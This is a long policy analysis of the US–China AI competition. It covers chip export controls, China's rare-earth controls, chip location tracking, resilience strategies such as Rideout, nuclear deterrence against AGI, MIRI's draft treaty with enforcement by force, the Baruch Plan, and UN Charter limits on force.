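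Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the president. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Another would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers, and the third concerns the tracking of chips. None of them was law as of early December 2026.

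### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China has much less computing power than the United States. In spring 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its data, and China about 15%. The data covered only a fraction of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs. Chinese chip production was not close to filling the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

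Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek admitted in a December 2025 technical report that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Developers have some reason to say this, because it makes their results look more impressive and may win them state support. But DeepSeek's account is more credible because the company was explaining a weakness in its own product.

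Smuggling has reduced the effect, though nobody knows well by how much. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle figure of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis now estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. That is between 750,000 and a million chips if each draws between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Kessler's figure implies that Huawei would need about four or five years to make as many, and Huawei's chips are weaker.

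Individual cases suggest the larger estimate is at least possible. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik, the Russian state outlet. The authorities also suspect Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, of sending Nvidia chips to China. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion, though only some of them may have involved diversion.

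The November rule has had a quicker effect on renting. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and use foreign data centres to run finished models. That would put more of the most sensitive work beyond American inspectors' reach.

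None of these figures shows how much more advanced Chinese AI would be without the controls. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 can't isolate their effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. American companies then began spending so much that China's share of world compute would have fallen even without the controls. Five of them spent over $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency.

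A fair comparison would need an estimate of how many chips Chinese companies would have bought at market prices, and how many of those would otherwise have gone to Americans, since Nvidia could not have supplied everyone. It would have to subtract the chips Chinese companies bought early because they feared a ban, and allow for the domestic chips they ordered only because they couldn't get Nvidia's. Estimating how much less capable Chinese models are as a result is harder still, because a shortage pushes engineers to find methods that need less compute, and Chinese developers can learn from published American work. The evidence supports the claim that controls have made compute scarce in China, but is weaker on whether they have extended the American lead by a particular number of months.

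### China's own controls

China has a chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and other components. It mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring a licence for each export of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Factories in other countries soon ran short, and in May Ford stopped making one of its cars in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. Carmakers need new magnets for every car, so China's chokepoint took effect faster than America's had.

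In October 2025, China greatly expanded its export controls, adding five more metals, processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials. For the first time, it also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even if these made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Exporters of materials for making advanced chips would have faced case-by-case review. The approach clearly copied American rules on chips made abroad, which had worked in a similar way for years.

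China suspended the October measures for a year that November, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It never suspended the April licences. China separately suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium and certain other materials to the United States. That suspension was due to lapse on 27 November 2026, but Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) says that Beijing extended it to 27 January 2027.

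These controls matter more to AI developers when they have little stock in reserve. Memory, advanced packaging and chipmaking capacity were all in short supply in 2026. Chinese export policy did not cause those shortages, but a late permit will affect a manufacturer sooner if it is already short of parts. Indium phosphide, which manufacturers use in lasers that carry data between AI servers, is closer to a case where policy has made a shortage worse. China has required export licences for it since February 2025. AXT, an American company that makes the material in China, has told investors that its sales depend on when the permits arrive.

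China's chokepoint on rare earths hurts more quickly than America's on chips, but China's customers can probably find a way around it sooner. Rare earths exist in many countries, and the obstacles to refining them elsewhere are mostly cost, pollution and lost expertise. ASML's EUV machines are far harder to copy.

### How two chokepoints produced a truce

The United States and China have already traded access to chip technology for access to magnets. In late May 2025, Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. By early July, after talks in London, it had lifted the restriction and China was approving more magnet exports. When the administration let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of the deal over magnets.

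The second round was larger. On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, which brought in thousands of subsidiaries. China announced its October controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of October, he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both sides backed off. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the American rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, the same year as China's pause.

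A simple calculation shows why such a truce can hold and why it might not last. Suppose the United States would gain 10 units, once, by cutting China off, but would lose 3 units every quarter from China's response until it found other suppliers. If finding them took a year, the United States would lose 12 units, so it would do better to hold back. If it took only three quarters, the loss would be 9, and China's threat would no longer be enough to deter it. China faces the same calculation about its supply of chips. Each side therefore has a reason to use the truce to become less dependent on the other, and whichever succeeds first has less reason to keep the truce.

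The truce has limited new measures more than old ones. The American ban on selling China the best chips and China's licences of April 2025 both stayed in place. The truce may also have weakened enforcement. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to stop Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments answered that they had been investigating the company since 2024. If Trump was right, China's leverage protected a suspected smuggling route without Beijing making a threat.

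Yet the November rule on remote access did not break the truce, even though BIS announced it the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. American officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Eight days after the announcement, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interprets this as an effort to avoid escalation. Beijing could also be waiting, since it extended both suspensions by only two months and can let them lapse in January without announcing anything new.

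### Chips that report where they are

If officials could locate a chip after its sale, they would regain some of the panopticon effect that they lose when it is sold. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that Congress may pass with the defence bill, is meant to make this possible. It would let companies verify a chip's location through inspections, their own declarations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

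The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, because it holds a secret key, and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives after four thousandths, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. A quick reply to a server in southern Malaysia would therefore show that the chip was not in China. A slow reply would be inconclusive, since the chip might have been smuggled or the connection might be poor. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

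The bill has supporters in both parties. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in its favour and acknowledged that they would profit from it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to the report. Foster's account, if accurate, suggests the industry's main worry is lost sales.

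A stronger proposal would make chips stop working unless someone regularly renewed their permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report, describes one version. Each chip would carry a licence that expired after a set time or amount of use, and would need a new licence signed with a secret key to keep running. A government that controlled the key could cut off chips it had already allowed to be sold, as well as future shipments.

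Buyers have reason to distrust this, since another country could shut down their data centres by doing nothing. A bug or a stolen key could affect every chip at once. Even the milder idea of checking chips' location has damaged trust in Nvidia in China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "back door" risks in its H20 chip and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors or kill switches, and its chief security officer argued publicly against adding them. Friendly governments have similar concerns, because the United States has changed its chip policy several times since 2025 and might do so again.

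Periodic permission would also remove part of the case for withholding. Export controls alarm the target less than sabotage does because they work slowly and leave it with what it already has. If Washington could let a licence expire next month, it could stop the target's training run almost as abruptly as a cyberattack would, and the target would have to treat the licence as the same kind of threat.

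### Whether each use weakens the next

The most common objection to withholding is that it encourages the target to develop its own alternatives. Farrell and Newman themselves warned about overuse. China's behaviour gives the objection some support. After Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. Because the supply had already been cut off once, they preferred to give the business to Huawei and other domestic makers, even if that put China's AI developers at some disadvantage.

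But China set up a large state fund to build its own chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls of October 2022, so only part of its later effort can be a response to them. That effort may also fail. Seven years after American pressure kept the first EUV machine out of China, no Chinese company sells one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips.

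This matters for the argument over whether to sell China chips such as the H200. Supporters say that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. But if Huawei is limited by manufacturing capacity rather than demand, as Kessler's figure suggests, it will sell everything it can make whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and the H200s will simply add to China's compute. The case for sales is stronger over a longer period, because the expectation of future sales persuades investors to pay for new factories. Selling China chips while withholding chipmaking machines leaves it with less reason and less ability to build its own chips, but gives up much of the delay that withholding was meant to achieve.

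The United States has learned the same lesson from China. In July 2025, three months after China began requiring licences for rare-earth exports, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. Earlier warnings about dependence on China had not led to action on that scale.

Whether to use up a chokepoint depends on when the advantage is needed. Suppose refusing to sell would hold China back for five years and then stop working. Someone who expects superintelligence within that time should refuse now and accept losing the leverage, because it may be worthless afterwards. It makes more sense to keep selling, and save the refusal for a crisis, if one expects a gradual contest over decades. Since 2022 the United States has blocked some sales and allowed others, which has warned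 China that it could be cut off while still supplying it with many chips.

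## The case that resilience is safer than sabotage

Sabotage and embargoes make a state safer by holding its rival back. Some strategists would instead make the state harder to hurt and accept that it has little control over how fast its rivals advance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name recalls nuclear planning, in which a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate.

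### What Rideout would protect

The first part of the strategy is to make American AI more resilient. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the measures as hardening and dispersing infrastructure, keeping spare capacity, and protecting key staff. A rival that expected American developers to recover quickly would have less reason to attack them.

The second part is to develop counters to the military capabilities that AI gives adversaries. A country with a much better drone force, for example, might be tempted to use it before others adapted, but less so if it expected the United States to adapt within months. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller would set up a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up this work, and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses.

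They don't offer Rideout as a way to reach AGI first. They think an all-out race is dangerous in itself, because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Sprinting also depends on five things: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, the benefits last, rivals don't attack in the meantime, and society copes with the disruption. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

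Frelinger and Mueller don't try to slow AI down either. Slowing a rival requires its consent or coercion, whereas a country can start protecting itself alone, and the protection is useful whether AGI comes soon, late or never. They prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and leaving American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. RAND has since published a broader strategy along these lines, Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to preserve options, on things such as emergency plans and tools for verifying agreements. The strategy aims at American advantage as well as human survival, so it is less neutral about the race than Rideout.

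The reviewer doubts Frelinger and Mueller's claim that Rideout would be relatively cheap. Spare data centres and stricter security use money and engineers that a company could put into research, and private companies have little reason to pay for national resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as part of how a country competes over the long run. That is persuasive if the contest lasts decades, but a company that expects to build AGI next year will see any delay as a serious setback.

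The reviewer also finds it inconsistent to doubt that anyone can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI. The two tasks do differ. Outsiders can observe more when an army adopts a new weapon than when a company changes its software, because the army has to test the weapon, manufacture it and train with it. But this difference helps little in detecting cyberweapons, which are also software.

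### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller had already compared ways of discouraging attacks on AI projects in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state can protect its projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack.

Protection includes active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. Its advantage is that it does not depend on promises or threats, because the defences are already in place when a rival considers attacking. But the state must pay for them in advance, and partial protection may be worth little, since the attacker can choose the weakest point. Mueller adds that poor odds deter an attacker only if trying is expensive. If stopping a project is worth 1,000 units to a rival and an attack costs 500, the rival needs at least an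 even chance of success. If a cyberattack costs 1 unit, one chance in a thousand is enough, and the rival can try again the following week.

Mueller's first category also covers destroying an adversary's means of attack before it can use them. That goes well beyond resilience and could start a major war between the United States and China.

Threats of retaliation may cost less, because both countries already pay for large armed forces. They are believable against a missile attack big enough to cripple American AI, since the attacker would be obvious and might face a nuclear response. They are much less so against limited sabotage. Few governments would expect a rival to risk a major war over one ruined training run, and a saboteur may hope to stay anonymous, though Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. Threatening to retaliate in kind also may not deter a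 state that is losing the race, because it might gladly accept damage to its own AI if the leader's suffered too. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen.

A government considering an attack compares it with what will happen if it does nothing, and reassurance works by making inaction look less dangerous. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. Washington could try to ease that fear by sharing technology or opening American projects to some scrutiny.

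But Beijing would judge these gestures by what it already believes about American intentions, and Washington could break its promises. Leaving American AI open to attack, as MAIM recommends, would be difficult even for a willing government. Many private companies own the data centres, and together they have enough spare capacity that China might not believe it could do enough damage.

A state will probably need some of each approach, though it can't protect its AI well and also reassure rivals by leaving it open to attack. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would disperse and defend its own in case the promise failed. The United States would also follow foreign progress closely and keep up in research, so that it never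 became frightened enough to attack first.

### Nuclear weapons as insurance

Resilience is a better choice than sabotage if a country can survive falling behind in AI. In the same collection as Mueller, Fearon argues that a country with nuclear weapons can survive it. These weapons let a weak state destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The enormous American lead in wealth and conventional arms hasn't changed that, and Fearon sees no reason why a lead in AI would.

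To escape the danger, a country with AGI would have to destroy all its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly every one that survived. A disarming attack requires a huge number of steps to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. Against 200 weapons, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would have only about a 13% chance of destroying them all, if the outcomes were independent. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, the chance that at least one survived would be nearly one in five.

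The weakest assumption in that calculation is that the weapons would fail independently, because an AI that broke into the opponent's command system might disable them all at once. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now. Fearon also argues that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

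He is even more doubtful about a perfect defence. An opponent can add decoys and missiles, or deliver its weapons some other way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

Fearon compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. A laggard whose survival was at stake would accept a very high risk, so it wouldn't need to attack the leader's data centres to protect itself from conquest.

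This covers only part of what a laggard might fear. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Those that do could still lose less vital contests, and Fearon accepts that better AI targeting might help China seize Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also offer no protection from an AI that has escaped its builders' control, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that threat. His argument does not address half of Hendrycks and colleagues' case for sabotage.

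Mazarr's plan addresses loss of control through alignment work and society-wide preparations such as better cybersecurity and disaster recovery. These preparations would also help with Fearon's greatest worry, individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. It is much less clear that they would protect anyone from a superintelligence.

### Beliefs about what AGI could do

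Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with the only superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They worry more about the speed of invention than about any one weapon, so showing that a perfect missile defence is impossible would not address their concern.

Fearon calls this style of argument "Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, he says, no policy can protect against it, and racing to build it makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to look for limits on what AGI could do. For example, it could not predict a general's coin toss without information about the toss, and any weapons it designed would still require manufacturing and training.

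Those limits make a disarming attack unlikely but don't rule it out. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that even a small chance matters when a country could lose everything. The same reasoning counts against sabotage, because attacking a nuclear power's most valued project has a small chance of starting a catastrophic war.

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether those beliefs are right. A government may attack if it thinks its nuclear forces are about to become useless, even if making them useless is technically impossible. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, though he admits that Washington has limited influence over how AGI is portrayed. AI companies attract investment by promising dramatic change, and their claims get more attention than the government's.

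Beliefs could also make an attack less likely. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. China would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than sabotage them, because sabotage would delay the technology it hoped to copy.

A government worried about its nuclear forces could also strengthen them instead of attacking. Fearon concedes that such an arms race would be expensive and would create its own dangers, but it would at least give a frightened leader an alternative to bombing a data centre.

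### Whether a lead of months is decisive

In 2026 the best models that anyone can download were not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that these open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so this lag roughly indicates the gap between the two countries. The actual gap could be smaller, because Chinese companies keep some of their models closed, or larger, because American laboratories may have stronger models that they haven't released.

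A follower only months behind the frontier can still do a great deal. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

A lead of a few months should matter little if weapons still take years to develop. If both countries need two years to turn a design into a working force, a follower that gets the design four months later will have the force four months later. The leader would have only those four months to exploit its advantage, and would know that retaliation was possible throughout. Mazarr also expects AI to advance unevenly, so that neither country leads in everything.

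An intelligence recursion could make the same gap much more important. Suppose research becomes ten times faster once AI systems take it over, and the leader reaches this point four months before the follower. In those four months, the leader makes 40 months of progress at the old rate. If the follower then speeds up tenfold too, it stays four months behind, but that gap is now equivalent to 40 months of ordinary progress. If it has less compute and speeds up only fivefold, the gap grows to 60 months of ordinary progress after another four months.

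Some critics think the small gap between the United States and China makes a decisive advantage unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises the same problem for Rideout, since a country that rode out the early stages of a recursion might only postpone its irrelevance.

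But a large lead in ability is decisive only if the leader can use it before the follower catches up. In this example, the leader would have to find a way to disable its opponent's nuclear forces or AI projects and carry it out. A software attack might be ready in time, but thousands of missile interceptors almost certainly would not be, unless AI had also transformed manufacturing. The recursion might also slow down if researchers ran short of compute or had to wait for physical experiments, and the follower could then close the gap. Resilience is therefore a reasonable strategy if military power still depends on manufacturing, but a poor one if software alone can defeat a nuclear state.

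Slow change can still be dangerous for those who fail to adapt. In a paper on international security, OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for finding a ship's longitude. Its inventors intended it for commercial navigation, but it soon exposed countries that had been safe from European navies.

### Getting through the uncertain period faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, and so assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba without knowing enough about each other's capabilities or intentions. She argues that the dangerous period would be shorter if AI developers moved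 faster and more openly.

For the openness Kreps has in mind, governments and rival companies would need to see enough to follow progress, such as test results and the amount of compute developers use, but companies wouldn't need to publish their code. She also hopes that AGI itself would reduce misunderstandings. It could help leaders foresee how an adversary would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals that ran similar simulations might form similar expectations. She acknowledges that the systems could make mistakes and that leaders might trust them too much.

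But speed and openness may conflict. Kreps recognises that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and a faster race gives each side more to gain from secrecy. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who also contributed to the collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

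A shorter period is safer only if the danger within it doesn't rise too much. A 2% chance of war each year adds up to about 26% over 15 years. If a faster race cut the period to three years but raised the annual chance to 10%, the total would be about 27%. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could shorten the period by many years. Brundage expected computers to outperform people at almost every valuable computer-based task by the end of 2027. On his timetable, a faster race could shorten the period only a little, and the case for openness is much stronger than the case for speed.

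### How hardening looks to a rival

Rivals would also have to believe that resilience was defensive, and MAIM's supporters advise against fortification because they expect rivals not to believe this. *Analytical Evaluation Report* likewise warns that Beijing could see Rideout's protective measures as a sign that the United States was preparing to break away from its competitors.

Mueller answers that most ways of protecting AI, unlike conventional weapons, add little offensive power. A thicker wall around a data centre threatens nobody directly. He also sees no drawback in getting better at identifying attackers, which makes anonymous sabotage riskier without making the defender more threatening. Spare capacity is more ambiguous. A second data centre lets a company recover if it loses the first, but until then the company can use both to train a larger model, and a rival may be unable to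 tell which purpose the company intended.

Mazarr draws a comparison with the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a first strike helped to keep the peace. This comparison is also less reassuring than it first appears, because a protected AI project, unlike a protected submarine, might become more capable each month. If the rival thinks the project will end in superintelligence, protecting it also protects the path to a monopoly.

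China's reaction would therefore depend on what its leaders expect from AI. If they expect a gradual contest, they may see a fortified American data centre much as they would a fortified power station. If they come to expect superintelligence within a year or two, the same fortifications could convince them that they must act before it is too late. Hardening is least provocative when few people fear an attack, but companies and governments also have the least reason to pay for it then.

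AI Futures' *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach. In its scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and deliberately leave their computing power vulnerable to destruction by one another. This avoids the suspicion that hardening causes, but it requires far more cooperation than Rideout does.

The United States could reduce the conflict without an agreement by protecting its nuclear forces, power grid and hospitals before its AI laboratories. Those defences would limit what a rival could gain from advanced AI, and would look less like a bid for dominance than fortified laboratories would. But American AI projects would remain open to the attacks that Frelinger and Mueller want to deter.

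## The case for force only to uphold an agreement

Another position accepts sabotage and even military strikes, but only to enforce limits that the attacker also observes. The target then knows what it will get for complying, which is an advantage over a bare threat. A government that stops a project because a rival demands it may fall behind, but under an agreement the rival has to stop too.

### From a threat of sabotage to a verified halt

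The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares such a halt with three other futures. One, called Threat of Sabotage, closely resembles MAIM.

Barnett and Scher think control that relies on sabotage could last only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, which is how long a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If breakout takes 12 months, and rivals need five months to notice and three to act, they have four months to spare. If AI systems that can do research cut the breakout time to six months, the same rivals would be two months too late. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can be repeated, since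 defenders learn from each attempt and attackers may run out of methods.

States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922, and could let one another monitor what remained. But a standoff with agreed monitoring and dismantling already has most of the elements of a treaty, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that it would look much like the system they want.

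Barnett and Scher's other reason for preferring a halt is that the threats of sabotage might lapse if the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither sought domination. Both could then still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher's own judgement is that Threat of Sabotage carries a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control, while a halt carries a low risk of both. The low rating for war fits a halt that countries have already accepted better than one that some of them must be forced to join.

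### What the draft treaty would do to violators

MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, spells out that use of force. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers had already exceeded that limit by early 2025, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

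The ban would apply to countries that never signed. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, another country might take a couple of years to catch up.

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, could then require more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, protective actions would come after milder steps such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker would have to announce what would make it stop, and could not annex territory or try to overthrow the target's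 government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

That last promise is hard to believe. If American missiles hit an unlicensed data centre in China, it would require Beijing to accept the attack as law enforcement because of an agreement it had signed years earlier.

The draft also requires less approval for an attack than for an inspection. A short-notice inspection of a suspect site needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory. A member that has "credible evidence" of a violation can attack without a vote, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. MIRI's researchers want the threat stated openly because they think it will deter members from cheating. But letting each member judge the evidence for itself brings back much of the danger under MAIM that a frightened government will act on bad intelligence.

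### Racing, threatening and agreeing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a more tentative conclusion. It argues that racing is against a country's own interest, even if the country wins, and uses a simple game to explain why. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of two states.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
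|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

On the first view, a state should race regardless of what its rival does, since 4 is better than 3 and 2 is better than 0. On the second, it should do what its rival does. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p is above one third. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but the game shows why a state that wants an agreement still needs confidence in the other side.

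Enforcement can help even if the supporters of racing are right about the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 units for racing would make holding back the better choice in both cases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and admit that few people have proposed concrete methods. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

They are undecided about deterrence. It could give safety researchers more time, but only until training no longer needed huge data centres. They acknowledge that it risks military escalation, particularly if AI projects became so secure against hackers that only missiles could stop them. A race also risks nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. They hope deterrence might allow time for useful cooperation, though enough hostility would ruin that cooperation.

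They think agreed and limited enforcement is unlikely to raise the risk of escalation. That is plausible for sanctions, but much less plausible for the strikes in MIRI's draft.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in June 1946, less than a year after it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman to negotiate at the United Nations, called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. It would also license safer activities and send inspectors anywhere.

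Baruch wanted punishment to be certain for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Each permanent member of the Security Council can veto its decisions, and he insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

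Baruch built his plan on an earlier American report that had left out automatic punishment and relied on warning instead. If a country seized the authority's plants, others would know at once and have time to respond. Dean Acheson, the senior State Department official who oversaw that report, thought Baruch's language on punishment would only give Moscow another reason to refuse.

The Soviet Union refused. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, which would have disarmed the United States before any inspection system existed. Moscow had few allies at the United Nations and expected to lose any vote on punishment if it gave up the veto. It also objected to foreigners controlling part of its economy. Under Baruch's timetable, it would have had to abandon its secret bomb programme while the Americans still had their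 weapons. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Historians still argue over whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. An AI agreement could avoid the problem with the timetable, because a limit on new training runs could bind both countries on the same day. But the leader would still have better models and more chips, and China would have reason to ask what happens to those. The problem of the veto is harder to solve. Baruch tried to abolish it for violators, while MIRI's draft lets members attack without a vote. Neither approach would do much to protect a great power that expects its rivals to accuse it falsely.

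### What the UN Charter permits

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force.

Many lawyers accept that a state can also act against an attack that is about to begin. The traditional test comes from an American complaint about a British raid in 1837, and allows force only when the need is immediate and leaves no time to deliberate. The American and British governments interpret imminence more broadly, considering how grave the attack would be and whether there would be a later chance to stop it. But most states and scholars reject preventive attacks. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

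MIRI's draft asserts that self-defence may require action before anyone builds superintelligence. If such a system would kill everyone, waiting for it to attack makes no sense. The legal difficulty is that a training run isn't an armed attack, and a developer that loses control of its AI by accident hasn't decided to attack anyone. The draft's precedents, which include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, show that states sometimes act before they are attacked, but not that the law allows it.

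The Charter also bans threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A state that publicly warned it would bomb a rival's data centre to prevent superintelligence would therefore probably break the Charter even if it never did so, which is a serious problem for MAIM. Covert cyber operations are less clear. Governments tend to judge them by their effects, so destroying equipment could count as force, while corrupting a file might count only as unlawful interference.

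A treaty could let its members consent in advance to some uses of force against them. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about how far a government can consent in advance to attacks that a later government opposes. Countries that never signed the treaty haven't consented, so members can't give one another the right to bomb them.

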